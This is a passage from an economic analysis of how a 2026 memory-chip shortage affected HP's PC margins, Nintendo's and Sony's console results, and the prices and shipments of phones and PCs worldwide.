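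This fits Parkhill's statement that higher prices and a shift to more expensive models had not fully covered the rising costs. But they came close, since profit per PC fell by 17%, much less than the 29% drop in the number of PCs sold. Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the division's profit came from selling fewer machines.

A strict measure of pass-through would compare the same PC at two dates, which the 98 cents does not do. HP was selling better machines that cost more to build, and the division's revenue includes accessories and services, which bring in about a third of its gross profit. Some costs, such as product development, don't shrink when HP sells fewer PCs, so lower sales by themselves reduce the profit on each machine.

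Higher prices were only one reason for the drop in shipments. Many companies had been replacing PCs as they moved to Windows 11, either because the old ones couldn't run it or because they wanted to upgrade both at once. In February HP estimated that about 60% of this replacement was complete, and by November it considered the work mostly finished, according to Alspach. Some customers had also bought early to avoid price rises, which reduced sales in the autumn.

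HP blamed the decline in its margin on tougher price competition and weak demand as well as memory costs, and interim chief executive Bruce Broussard said retailers and distributors had reported slower sales and higher inventories late in the quarter, according to ChannelNews' *HP PC Revenue Jumps 14% As Unit Sales Plunge 29%*. Ketan Patel, who runs the PC division, later said that inventory was higher than normal and that HP's efforts to correct this had also hurt margins, according to MarketBeat's *HP Sees PC Shipments Falling in 2027 but Bets on AI*. HP did not say how much each cause contributed to the decline.

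### Why the headline figures look better

#### Tariff refunds

HP received tariff refunds worth 26 cents a share in the second half of its financial year, after a US Supreme Court ruling in February. Without them, adjusted earnings for the full year would have been $3.07 a share, down from the $3.12 that HP (2025) reported for the previous year. Adjusted earnings for the final quarter would have been 68 cents a share, down 27% from a year earlier instead of 11%.

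The refunds also explain most of the amount by which HP beat analysts' forecasts. HP earned 83 cents a share in the final quarter, while analysts had expected 74 cents. It had told investors to expect 8 cents of refunds and received 15, so the larger refund accounted for 7 of the 9 extra cents. 24/7 Wall St. attributed the result to the refund, which is mostly right, although HP would have beaten the forecast by 2 cents without the extra refund.

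#### Printing

Printing brought in about $4.2 billion in the final quarter, little more than a third as much as PCs, but made more than twice as much operating profit. It earned roughly $830 million, a margin of 19.7%, while the PC division earned about $350 million.

HP's printing business also had cost problems, but in May HP attributed them to oil-related materials and transport. The printing margin was 0.8 points higher than a year earlier using the year-earlier figure from HP's 2025 call, or 1.2 points higher using the lower figure from 24/7 Wall St.

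Tariff refunds probably account for much of that improvement. HP said the refunds had lifted its printing margin in the May to July quarter, when the margin would otherwise have been near the bottom of its normal range of 16 to 19%. HP had forecast a margin in the lower half of that range for the final quarter, excluding refunds.

#### Share buybacks and restructuring costs

HP bought back 46.7 million shares during the year, about 5% of the total. Buybacks raise earnings per share by dividing profit among fewer shares. Without refunds, total profit therefore fell by a larger percentage than earnings per share, which dropped 5 cents.

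Adjusted earnings also exclude the cost of HP's restructuring program but include the savings from it. Under standard accounting rules, which include that cost, earnings fell from $2.65 to $2.62 a share. Without the refunds, they would have fallen 11%, to $2.36.

#### Cash flow

HP's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, rose from $2.9 billion to $3.3 billion. This also makes the year look better than it was. At the end of October, HP was holding inventory for an average of 84 days, collecting from customers after 39 days and paying suppliers after 155, so it was in effect using its suppliers' money for about a month.

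When parts become more expensive, a company in this position owes its suppliers more, which temporarily increases its cash without making its products more profitable. The benefit can reverse when sales slow and unsold goods pile up. HP's free cash flow in the final quarter was $0.8 billion, about half as much as a year earlier.

#### The forecast for 2027

HP expects to earn $3.15 to $3.45 a share in its 2027 financial year. The middle of that range, $3.30, is close to the $3.33 it earned in 2026, but the forecast excludes the cost of stock-based compensation, the shares HP gives employees as part of their pay. The 2026 figure includes that cost, so the forecast looks higher than it would if HP had calculated both the same way.

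Reports also disagree about whether HP's forecasts include tariff refunds. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, says they do, but AktienCheck's *HP Aktie* says the 2027 forecast assumes no further refunds.

If the forecast does exclude refunds, it is fairest to compare it with the $3.07 a share that HP earned without them in 2026. The middle of the range would then be 7% higher, but some or all of that increase would come from the change in how HP treats stock-based pay. The forecast is therefore poor evidence that HP's profits will recover in 2027. HP's forecast for the PC margin is more useful. Patel expects the margin to rise from 3.0% in the final quarter to its normal range by the end of the 2027 financial year.

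### What HP's responses achieved

HP had announced most of its responses by November 2025. Some worked quickly but ran out, while others took most of the year to have much effect.

#### Supply agreements and inventory

The long-term agreements secured HP's memory supply, which was what it needed most. In August Parkhill said the company was getting enough memory to meet customer demand, and HP never blamed its falling shipments on a lack of chips.

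The agreements gave much less protection from higher prices. When an analyst asked in February whether they fixed the price as well as the quantity, HP's executives said only that the agreements protected the company's supply.

HP's stockpiled memory held down costs for only a few months, helping the company beat its forecast in the spring. By August most of the benefit had gone, and more expensive inventory was starting to raise costs. Part of the drop in PC margins after April was therefore a delayed result of earlier price rises.

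HP ended October with $12.3 billion of inventory, 11 more days' worth than three months earlier. That total includes finished goods and parts other than memory.

#### Redesign and cheaper parts

HP approved new suppliers and offered PCs with less memory. It also used software that companies install to monitor their employees' PCs. The software shows how much memory each employee uses, so HP can recommend a cheaper configuration to a customer that would otherwise have ordered more memory than it needed.

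The company credited its good spring results partly to redesign and cheaper components, but did not say how much they saved. In August it said that larger design changes took time and were only beginning to help. Memory's share of the parts bill still rose to about 40%, so these measures at most slowed the increase.

#### More expensive models

AI PCs, which have processors designed to run AI models on the machine itself, rose from about 30% of HP's shipments in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year to nearly 60% a year later. Total shipments fell 29%, so HP shipped about 40% more AI PCs and about 60% fewer other PCs.

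HP says that companies want AI PCs because running AI in the cloud is expensive and sending data there can be slow or insecure. On the August call, a Bank of America analyst raised the possibility that AI PCs were becoming the standard choice when companies replaced their computers. If so, part of the shift would have happened without a memory shortage or much interest in local AI.

The shift raised revenue but left HP weaker in cheaper PCs. In November 2025 Enrique Lores, then chief executive, said that shortages usually hit low-end products hardest. A year later, Patel said that costs had risen for PCs priced between $500 and $800, but customers still expected low prices. HP had launched the OmniBook 5, a laptop designed for that price range, in October 2026 to win back sales.

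#### Higher prices

Parkhill described price increases as HP's last step, after cutting costs and changing its products. HP can change prices in its online shop immediately, but Patel said some contracts delay an increase by a few months. During that delay, HP pays more for memory while still selling at the old price.

Higher prices were probably the most effective response, since they produced much of the 61% increase in revenue per PC. HP declined to separate their effect from that of better models and added services. The higher prices also reduced demand, particularly among consumers, some of whom could no longer afford the PCs they wanted.

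#### Job cuts and other savings

In November 2025 HP announced a program to save about $1 billion a year by the end of its 2028 financial year, partly by using AI in its own work. It expected to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs and spend about $650 million on restructuring. HP aimed to be saving $300 million a year by October 2026, only slightly more than the $250 million by which PC profit fell in the final quarter alone.

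### Other PC and phone makers

HP's competitors Apple, Dell and Lenovo also raised prices, according to *HP trotz robuster Zahlen mit enttäuschendem Ausblick*, a Reuters report published by cash.ch. The table shows how the shortage affected six other companies and what else influenced their results.

| Company | Effect of the shortage | Other influences |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Profit more than halved in its latest quarter, and it then raised phone and tablet prices | Fierce competition in the Chinese car market |
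| Lenovo | Raised prices, but reported strong PC growth in November | Also sells servers |
| Dell | Raised prices | Sells servers for AI data centers, so it also gains from the AI boom |
| Apple | Raised prices | Sells mostly expensive devices and earns a lot from services |
| Qualcomm | Warned in February that a lack of memory would limit phone production | Sells processors, so its sales depend on how many phones other companies build |
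| Canon | Shares fell 10% between January and mid-May | A lower share price doesn't show what Canon paid for memory |

Lenovo is the best candidate for a company that bought a lot of memory and still did well. ChannelNews contrasts its growth with the drop in HP's shipments. But price increases can raise any PC maker's revenue during a shortage, and HP's PC revenue grew by 14% while the division's profit fell by 41%. Strong growth at Lenovo therefore doesn't prove that its PCs were more profitable.

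HP's accounts allow a partial test of Fabien Yip's two factors, memory's share of costs and bargaining power.

#### Memory's share of costs

Over the full year, memory's share of HP's parts bill more than doubled, and HP's PC margin fell by almost half. These results fit the idea that margins fall when memory makes up a larger share of the parts bill.

HP's margin rose slightly in the quarter from February to April, while memory prices were doubling, because HP was using up cheaper inventory and customers were buying early. Anyone who judged HP by memory's share of its costs that spring would have been right to expect damage to its margin, but would have expected it too soon.

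#### Bargaining power with suppliers

HP got all the memory it needed, as ABI Research had predicted large companies would, but its PC margin still fell to 3.0%. Samsung's phone business lost money even though Samsung is the world's largest memory maker. That result depends partly on the price the phone business pays for Samsung's own chips.

A Morgan Stanley analyst said on HP's August call that even Nvidia, whose AI processors use huge amounts of memory, expected memory costs to reduce its margins the following year. Being an important customer helps a company obtain chips, but these cases suggest it does little to keep the price down when demand exceeds what the factories can make.

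#### Bargaining power with customers

The clearest evidence in HP's accounts is the difference in revenue between its business and consumer PCs, which are covered by the same supply agreements. In the final quarter, HP sold 28% fewer PCs to businesses and 31% fewer to consumers, but revenue from businesses rose 23% while revenue from consumers fell 7%.

Revenue per PC therefore rose about 71% for business customers and only about 35% for consumers. HP could charge businesses far more without losing a larger share of its sales to them than to consumers. Some of the difference comes from what businesses bought, since workstations and services are mainly business products, but the rest is hard to explain unless businesses were also less sensitive to price. A company can postpone replacing its staff's PCs for a while, but a family with an old laptop can often wait longer.

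This helps explain why Yip considered phone makers more exposed than PC makers. Phone makers sell mainly to consumers, while HP earned more than 70% of its PC revenue from businesses in the May to July quarter. The losses at Samsung's phone business also support Yip's view. But the gap between phones and PCs was smaller than Yip's labels of high and medium risk might suggest, since PC profit fell 41% and Xiaomi's fell by more than half.

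Yip's two factors don't include a company's other businesses, which also mattered. Printing profits reduced the harm to HP's shareholders, as chip profits did for Samsung's.

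## What the accounts of Nintendo and other console makers show

In May 2026 Nintendo forecast that US tariffs and more expensive components, chiefly memory, would cost it about 100 billion yen in the year to March 2027. That was about $670 million at the exchange rate it assumed, or 27% of its forecast operating profit. It also announced higher prices for the Switch 2, the console it launched in June 2025. Its operating profit rose 49% from April to September 2026, but a refund of earlier tariffs and a weaker yen accounted for nearly all of the increase.

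### The May forecast

Nintendo nearly doubled its sales to 2,313 billion yen in the year to March 2026 and made an operating profit of 360 billion yen, according to its *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (8 May 2026). For the following year, it expected sales to fall 11%, operating profit to rise slightly to 370 billion yen, and Switch 2 sales to fall from 19.86 million consoles to 16.5 million.

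Press reports focused on net profit, which Nintendo expected to fall 27%. The expected fall came from non-operating income, which includes currency gains and which the company forecast would drop from 182 billion yen to 60 billion. Memory costs reduce operating profit, which Nintendo still expected to grow.

The 100 billion yen works out to about 6,060 yen ($40) for each of 16.5 million consoles. Memory must account for less than that, because the total also includes tariffs and other components. Nintendo has not said how much each contributes.

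The total may also overstate the increase from the previous year, when Nintendo was already paying tariffs. An investor asked whether the tariff part was the full amount or only the change from the previous year, according to Perfectly Nintendo's *Nintendo Financials (May 2026)* (2026). Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, replied that the company had calculated the effect of rising component prices and then added the effect of tariffs, according to GamesBeat's *Nintendo says tariffs and memory chip prices could cost $700M*. His answer suggests that the tariff part is the full amount but doesn't confirm it.

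Earlier, in February, Furukawa had said that memory prices had not significantly affected the Switch 2's profitability in the last quarter of 2025, and that he did not expect them to in the following quarter. Nintendo's *Nine Months Financial Results Briefing for Fiscal Year Ending March 2026 (Online)* (2026) attributes this to long-term negotiations with suppliers and to stocks of components and finished consoles. These protected Nintendo from higher prices for a few months, as HP had also been protected.

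### The price rises

Nintendo raised the price of the Switch 2 by very different amounts in its three main markets.

| Market | Date in 2026 | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25 May | 49,980 yen | 59,980 yen | 20% |
| United States | 1 September | $449.99 | $499.99 | 11% |
| Europe | 1 September | €469.99 | €499.99 | 6% |

Jiji Press' *Nintendo to Raise Switch 2 Price by 10,000 Yen* (2026) reports that Nintendo blamed memory prices for the price increase in Japan. Furukawa, however, told investors that no single factor was responsible, and listed exchange rates and oil prices alongside memory and other components.

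The differences in price increases between markets support the broader explanation. Memory prices don't depend on where Nintendo sells the console, so they alone would justify a similar increase everywhere. Excluding sales tax and using Nintendo's assumed exchange rates, the increases are about 9,100 yen in Japan, 7,500 yen in the United States and 4,400 yen in Europe.

The weak yen probably explains much of the larger increase in Japan. Nintendo buys most of its console parts in dollars, and the old Japanese price was worth only about $300 before tax, compared with $450 in the United States. The new price is worth about $360.

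Furukawa said the price rises would recover only part of the extra cost. To meet its forecast, Nintendo has to sell about 10 million consoles between October 2026 and March 2027, all at the new prices. If retailers take none of the increase, those sales would bring in an extra 44 to 91 billion yen, depending on where Nintendo sells them. Nintendo could recover a large part of the 100 billion yen within the year, though higher prices will put off some buyers.

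### How a console maker earns its money

Console makers usually earn little on each console and much more on the games its owner buys later. Furukawa said Nintendo first tries to increase the number of consoles in use and then sells software for them. He said the company has traditionally tried to avoid selling consoles at a loss worldwide overall, so it could still lose money on them in one country.

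Nintendo doesn't report separate profits for hardware and software, but its results for the launch year allow a rough estimate of the gross margin on hardware. Hardware, including accessories, rose from 44% to 67% of sales in its game business, and the company's gross margin fell from 61% to 39%. Hardware sales grew by about 1,020 billion yen and all other sales by about 128 billion, while gross profit grew by only 199 billion. If the extra non-hardware sales earned a gross margin of 80%, the extra hardware sales earned between 9% and 10%.

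This estimate assumes that margins on Nintendo's existing business didn't change. The company received about 63,000 yen in hardware revenue for each console it sold that year, so a 10% margin would be about 6,300 yen. An extra cost of 6,060 yen would take up nearly all of that. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because tariffs had already reduced the margin, but they show why Furukawa thought keeping the old prices would seriously damage hardware profits.

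#### Why a console maker may absorb the cost

Suppose a company earns $40 on each console and another $200 on the games its owner later buys. If memory prices add $40 to the cost of each console, the company loses all its profit on the console but only a sixth of its total profit from that customer. Raising the price by $40 restores the full $240 per customer. But if the higher price drives away more than one buyer in six, the company would earn more by keeping the old price.

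A PC maker earns much less from its customers after the sale than a console maker does, so it has less reason to hold its price down. A console maker's decision depends more on how long it expects higher costs to last. Furukawa said Nintendo could have kept its prices and concentrated on selling more consoles if it had expected the increase in costs to pass quickly. Nintendo raised its prices because it expected high component prices, and unfavorable exchange rates and oil prices, to continue for years.

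He gave investors a similar answer in November, according to GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo "bearing" Switch 2 manufacturing costs to avoid price hikes*. Nintendo tries to absorb moderate cost increases through more efficient production and lower profits. It considers raising prices when absorbing the increases would no longer leave it a healthy profit.

#### How software sales soften the loss

Console owners can keep buying games even if nobody buys a new console. From April to June 2026, Nintendo sold 33.81 million games for the original Switch, released in 2017, and 9.46 million for the Switch 2. Many original Switch games also run on the Switch 2.

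Downloads made up 61.5% of Nintendo's software revenue that quarter, and the company doesn't have to buy a memory chip for each one. Games sold in shops come on cards that contain chips, and Furukawa said rising component prices had affected those too, though less than consoles.

Weak console sales hurt a console maker mostly in later years, because someone who decides against a Switch 2 in 2026 won't buy games for it in 2027 or 2028. Nintendo's accounts for 2026 therefore can't show the full cost of the customers it loses by raising prices.

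### Nintendo's results from April to September 2026

Nintendo's two quarters since the forecast were very different. The table compares them with the same quarters of 2025.

| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (billion yen) | 572.3 | 517.8 | 527.2 | 448.2 |
| Operating profit (billion yen) | 56.9 | 142.5 | 88.2 | 73.9 |
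| Operating margin | 9.9% | 27.5% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Switch 2 consoles (million) | 5.82 | 3.82 | 4.54 | 2.67 |
| Digital sales (billion yen) | 69.8 | 132.7 | 85.6 | 116.5 |

The April to June figures come from the August edition of Nintendo's *Financial Results Explanatory Material* (2026). The July to September 2026 figures come from Theriault's *Nintendo Reveals Earnings For Second Quarter Of 2026-27 Fiscal Year* (2026). Sales and profit for the same quarter a year earlier are Nintendo's reported first-half totals for that year minus its April to June figures.

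Over the six months, operating profit was about 216 billion yen, up 49%, although sales fell 12%.

#### The refund and the yen

In the first of those quarters, Nintendo recorded a refund of about $300 million for US tariffs, which it had mostly not passed on to customers. The refund was worth about 48 billion yen at that quarter's average exchange rate. Without it, Nintendo's operating profit for the six months would have risen 16%.

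Nintendo estimates that exchange rates added another 22 billion yen to operating profit between April and June. A weaker yen makes its foreign sales worth more in yen, though it also raises the cost of parts. The refund and this currency effect total 70 billion yen, almost all of the 71 billion yen increase in half-year operating profit. Exchange rates probably affected the following quarter too.

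Nintendo's first-half net profit would have fallen without the refund. It rose by about 22 billion yen, and the refund would have been worth about 33 billion even after tax at around 30%. Jiji Press' *Nintendo Logs 11 Pct Rise in 1st-Half Net Profit* nevertheless attributes the increase to strong software sales.

#### Comparison with the launch

The Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025, and Nintendo sold 5.82 million that month. Few products sell as well a year after launch, so a large drop would have been likely even if memory had stayed cheap. Nintendo's forecast for the full year already assumed a 17% decline.

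Comparing against the launch quarter also makes the rise in profit look better. Hardware fell from 79% of the game business's sales in that quarter to 55% a year later, and Nintendo's gross margin rose from 32% to 54%. The refund accounts for about 9 of those 22 percentage points, and the shift from hardware to software probably explains much of the rest.

Engadget's *Switch 2 sales fell by almost 40 percent after Nintendo increased prices* reports the half-year decline accurately, but its headline overstates the role of the price rise. Nintendo raised US and European prices on 1 September, so customers there paid the old price for five of the six months. Console sales had already fallen 34% from April to June.

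#### The US price rise

In September, the first month at the new price, Americans bought 14% fewer Switch 2 consoles than a year earlier and spent 12% less on them. newmoney's *Βουτιά 16% στα λειτουργικά κέρδη της Nintendo*, a Greek report on the results, cites these figures from the research firm Circana. Some people probably bought in August to avoid the increase, which would exaggerate the effect of the higher price.

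Revenue per console rose only about 2%, although the price had gone up 11%. One likely reason is that in 2025 Nintendo also sold the console in a more expensive bundle with the game *Mario Kart World*, but stopped shipping the bundle in December.

The 14% fall was much smaller than the 41% fall in Nintendo's worldwide sales for the quarter. The 14% figure covers consumer purchases and the 41% figure covers consoles Nintendo sold, mostly to retailers, so the two can differ when shops run down their stock. Still, the September figures provide little evidence that the US price rise caused most of the quarter's decline.

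#### Memory costs and new games

Nintendo's operating profit fell 16% to 73.9 billion yen from July to September, below the 88.1 billion analysts had expected. Sales fell 15%, so its operating margin was almost the same as a year earlier.

The margin should have been higher, because digital sales had grown by about 31 billion yen and income from films, merchandise and mobile games by about 11 billion, helped by *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie*. Both usually have much higher margins than consoles. More expensive components are a likely reason it was not higher. Research and development spending, which had risen by 10 billion yen in the previous quarter, is another.

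Analysts also blamed a lack of major new games. Nintendo released three games of its own between July and September, and each sold more than a million copies. The most successful, *Rhythm Heaven Groove*, sold 2.89 million. Serkan Toto, who runs the games consultancy Kantan Games, said Nintendo would have no blockbuster until its next financial year, according to CNA's *Sony profit jumps on 'Spider-Man'*. Furukawa has said that major games greatly increase console sales, and cited *Pokémon Pokopia*, which lifted Switch 2 sales in March. A weak list of games therefore plausibly reduces console sales, but nobody has measured by how much.

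The table separates Nintendo's own figures from the explanations that others have offered.

| Influence | Nintendo's figure | Evidence or opinion from others |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, other components and tariffs | About 100 billion yen for the full year, with no breakdown | newmoney names component costs as a reason for the lower summer profit |
| Tariff refund | About $300 million, April–June | – |
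| Exchange rates | +22.2 billion yen of operating profit, April–June | – |
| Digital sales | Up 63 billion yen in April–June and about 31 billion in July–September, with no profit figure | – |
| US price rise | Included in the forecast, with no separate figure | Circana's 14% fall in September sales |
| Comparison with the launch | Unit sales and hardware's share of sales, with no effect on profit | Kazunori Ito of Morningstar expected a slowdown, but not so soon |
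| Few major new games | None | Toto's view |

Ito's comment comes from GamingBolt's *Nintendo Announces 16 Percent Decline in Operating Profits in Latest Fiscal Quarter*.

#### What the unchanged forecast implies

In November Nintendo kept its forecasts of 370 billion yen in operating profit and 16.5 million Switch 2 sales. It had already earned 58% of the profit but sold only 39% of the consoles.

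To reach its sales target, Nintendo must sell 10 million consoles between October and March, 5% more than in the same months a year earlier, and at higher prices. On 5 November it released a remake of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, which Toto expected to give the company a solid quarter.

The profit target is much easier to meet. Nintendo could earn 29% less than in the second half of the previous year and still reach it. The company may be cautious, or it may expect expensive memory to cut further into its profits once its older stock runs out. Furukawa said in November that the memory situation had not changed much, that Nintendo could get enough chips and that it wasn't considering another price rise.

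### PlayStation and Xbox

Sony sold 2.6 million PlayStation 5 consoles between July and September 2026, down 35% from 4 million a year earlier. The drop was nearly as large as Nintendo's, even though the PlayStation 5 came out in 2020 and no recent launch had raised its year-earlier sales.

Sony said in July that it had secured enough memory for the consoles it planned to sell. That doesn't rule out a shortage, because a company can plan to sell fewer consoles when memory is expensive. Toto said Sony would have done even better if more units of the PlayStation 5 Pro, its most powerful model, had been available. Some customers may also have been waiting for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, which was due on 19 November and which analysts expected to help Sony's games business.

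Sony's overall operating profit rose 45% to 622 billion yen, helped by a Spider-Man film, and the company raised its forecast for the year by 9%. It also improved its outlook for music and for the image sensors it sells to phone makers. These businesses protected Sony's shareholders much as printing protected HP's. Lin Tao, Sony's finance chief, said that with memory so expensive, keeping existing players active would be important for profits while the company invests in its next console.

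Sony and Microsoft had also raised console prices. GamesRadar+ called Nintendo's increase in Britain "more merciful" than theirs. In the United States, total spending on consoles rose 12% in September even though spending on the Switch 2 fell 12%. Spending on other consoles, mainly PlayStation and Xbox, must therefore have grown by more than 12%. Higher prices could account for that growth, so neither company necessarily sold more consoles.

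Microsoft's overall results are a poor guide to how memory costs affect Xbox. Consoles bring in a small part of its revenue, and the company is also one of the hyperscalers whose data centers compete with console makers for memory.

### Did memory costs cause the fall in Nintendo's shares?

Nintendo's share price fell sharply after its results in both February and May. In February, the evidence points mainly to causes other than memory prices. Bloomberg's *Nintendo’s Profit Disappoints Even as Memory Prices Climb* (2026) attributes the weak profit to US tariffs and to a larger proportion of sales in Japan, where the console was cheapest. Furukawa had just said that memory had no significant effect on that quarter, but might reduce profits later if prices stayed high. Bloomberg's *Nintendo Shares Drop 11% After Switch 2 Profit Underwhelms* (2026) reports that investors were also worried about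 this risk.

The evidence that memory costs hurt Nintendo's shares is stronger for May, when the company first put a figure on those costs and raised prices because of them. On 11 May the shares fell as much as 9.9%, to 6,908 yen. But investors were also reacting to lower expected console sales and a 27% fall in forecast net profit. Gulf News' *Nintendo shares plunge after profit warning* reports that analysts also pointed to the weak list of new games.

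Nintendo's forecast can be used to estimate roughly how much of the fall in its shares memory costs could explain. Without the extra 100 billion yen of costs, the company would have expected an operating profit of at most 470 billion yen. Its actual forecast of 370 billion is up to 21% lower. If investors had assumed that all the extra costs came from memory and were permanent, the shares should have fallen by about a fifth. They fell by more than 30% between the start of the year and mid-May.

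A fifth is a generous estimate of the direct effect, because the 100 billion includes tariffs and investors probably didn't expect the shortage to be permanent. Memory could still have done more damage indirectly if investors expected costs to keep rising after March 2027, or higher console prices to reduce game sales for years. Furukawa said that component prices could also affect the following year, and that a higher price makes it harder for people to decide to buy a console.

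## What households and other buyers paid

Market-wide figures are a better guide than share prices and company accounts to how much of the cost customers paid. Buyers worldwide will spend about 11% more on smartphones in 2026 than in 2025 and get 14% fewer of them, based on December estimates from the market research firm IDC.

A chip shortage can raise the price of the same laptop, lead shops to offer a weaker one at the old price, or cause buyers to put off the purchase and keep an old machine. Only the price increase appears directly in a price index.

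### Shipments and average prices

| | 2025 | 2026 estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | −14% |
| Average smartphone price | $455 | $586 | +29% |
| Spending on smartphones | about $580 billion | about $640 billion | +11% |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | −14% |
| Average PC price | about $950 | about $1,150 | about +21% |
| Spending on PCs | about $280 billion | about $293 billion | about +5% |

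The shipment figures and phone prices come from Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), and the spending totals are price times quantity. The PC prices are rougher. The 2026 price is derived from IDC's forecast for 2027 in IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026), and the 2025 price from an IDC forecast in Tom's Hardware's *2026 PC shipment forecast slashed amid memory shortages* (2026).

Prices were still accelerating at the end of the year. IDC expects the average phone to cost $736 in the fourth quarter, 42% more than a year earlier. It expects PC prices to be up 35% overall but only 28% for consumers, which implies an increase of more than 35% for businesses. HP's accounts also showed larger increases for businesses than for consumers.

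In November 2025, IDC forecast that PC shipments would fall 2.4% in 2026. It changed the forecast to an 11.3% decline in March 2026 and a 13.9% decline in December. The decline grew in December only because IDC had raised its figure for 2025 shipments from 284.7 million to about 296 million. Its forecast for 2026 shipments rose slightly, from 252.5 million PCs in March to 255 million in December.

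PC shipments rose 3% in the first quarter, according to HotHardware's *PC Market Braces For Pricing Volatility As Memory Shortage Extends To 2027* (2026), then fell 3.8% in the second and 20.1% in the third. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes much of the third-quarter drop to PC makers and shops that had stocked up early to avoid price increases. Household purchases probably fell earlier and more gradually than shipments did.

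#### Asia Pacific

In March 2026 IDC projected that PC shipments in Asia Pacific, including Japan and China, would fall 13.7%, from 106.6 million to 92.0 million. It blamed component shortages and higher prices, but also weaker demand after an unusually good year. Shipments had grown 11.6% in 2025 because companies replaced old PCs before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10, and because schools in India, Indonesia and Japan bought in bulk, according to FutureFive's *Asia-Pacific PC shipments seen falling 13.7% in 2026* (2026).

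That growth rate puts 2024 shipments at about 95.5 million. The projection for 2026 is only 4% below that, so most of the expected 13.7% fall would return the region to its level before the replacement wave. The memory shortage could still account for much of the fall, since PC sales might have stayed high without it, but the 13.7% figure doesn't measure the damage it caused.

Phones are a partial check because no Windows deadline prompted people to replace them. World phone shipments are falling by 14% in 2026, about as much as PC shipments, so a drop of that size can happen without a replacement wave ending.

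### The disappearance of cheap devices

Makers of cheap phones earn so little on each one that they can't absorb much extra cost. Companies shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025. In *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) report that shipments of these phones fell almost 60% year over year in the second quarter of 2026. They expected iPhone shipments to fall 1.3% for the year and Android shipments to fall 24.3%. IDC has since reduced the forecast Android decline to 21.4%.

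Poorer regions buy more cheap phones, so their phone shipments fall more. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa, 19% in Central and Eastern Europe and 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones shipped early in the year cost more than $800.

In March the research firm Omdia forecast that shipments of PCs under $500 would fall 28% in 2026, while those at $900 and above would grow slightly. It also expected a 28% drop for Chrome devices, which schools buy in large numbers on tight budgets. FutureFive's *PC shipments to plunge in 2026 on memory shortages* adds that suppliers were discontinuing some of the older memory and storage parts that cheap PCs use, so even a maker willing to sell these PCs at a loss might be unable to build them.

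Apple was an exception. Its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo, sold well enough for IDC to raise its notebook forecast, and Apple shipped 10% more computers in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to IT-Online's *PC shipments tank as memory crunch bites* (2026). Plenty of buyers still wanted inexpensive computers, at least from a company large enough to secure the memory for them.

#### What this does to the average price

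In December, Nabila Popal of IDC pointed out that the loss of cheap models raises the average price by itself (Bez Kabli, *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million*, 2026).

By a rough estimate, the drop in shipments of cheap phones accounts for more than half of the increase IDC expects in the average phone price. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and the average price of all phones to rise from $455 to $682. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the others must have averaged about $690 in 2025. If neither price changed, the loss of cheap phones alone would raise the overall average to about $585 by 2027.

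This probably overstates the effect, because the same phone drops out of the cheap group when its price goes from $180 to $210. Even so, the 29% rise in the average price for 2026 doesn't mean that a typical phone costs 29% more. Someone who would have bought a $90 phone may face a much larger increase or find nothing to buy, while someone choosing between expensive phones may pay only a little extra.

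### Weaker products and postponed purchases

In February IDC expected some companies to reduce memory instead of raising prices. A phone that had 12 gigabytes of working memory and 256 of storage a year earlier might now have 8 and 128 for the same price, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. By November Counterpoint was reporting that phone makers had cut memory, raised prices and dropped less profitable models. TrendForce found that suppliers shipped fewer bits of phone memory in the third quarter, which could reflect fewer phones, less memory in each, or both.

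Dell launched a new XPS 13 laptop in June at $699, with 8 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage. A MacBook Neo at that price had the same amounts. Both laptops were new, cheaper models, so they don't prove that either company cut the memory in an existing product. Omdia had warned in March that people would move to more expensive PCs without necessarily getting better ones.

People who buy memory on its own can't avoid the increase as easily, because the chips make up most of the price. Chris Barber, who runs a computer business in Baltimore, said in June that memory he had sold for $100 six months earlier now cost $300, and that some customers would do better to buy a new computer. By late 2025, some shops had stopped displaying memory prices because they changed so often. Both reports come from *AI has become latest US inflation problem*, a Bloomberg article published in The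 Straits Times.

Some buyers delayed their purchases. Martin Wang, who repairs computers near Boston, said that students were choosing less powerful machines or putting off buying one, according to CBS News' *Ridiculously expensive*. His repair business was growing as a result. Phone sales in shops were down 22% in China during the Singles Day shopping festival in November and 30% in India over the same period, Mediasat reports. These figures count sales to customers, so early stocking by shops can't explain the declines. They don't separate people who were waiting from those who had bought a used phone or given up.

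### Official price statistics

| Prices | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, South Korea | Year to November 2026 | +25.1% |
| Tablets and other portable devices, South Korea | Year to November 2026 | +24.3% |
| Computers and peripherals, United States | September 2025 to March 2026 | +0.4% |
| Computers and peripherals, United States | July to October 2026 | +5.8% |
| Smartphones, United States | July to October 2026 | +0.1% |
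| Imported computers, peripherals and chips, United States | Year to October 2026 | about +27% |

South Korea has the clearest increase in shop prices. Prices for durable goods as a whole rose 5.3% there in the year to November, the most in more than 17 years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI boom sends device prices soaring*.

In the United States, computer prices fell 4% between September and December 2025 and were barely above their September level by March, according to FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026). DRAM contract prices had nearly tripled by then, so old inventory and delayed price rises were probably still protecting households from higher memory costs. Larger increases came later. The July to October changes in the table compound the monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

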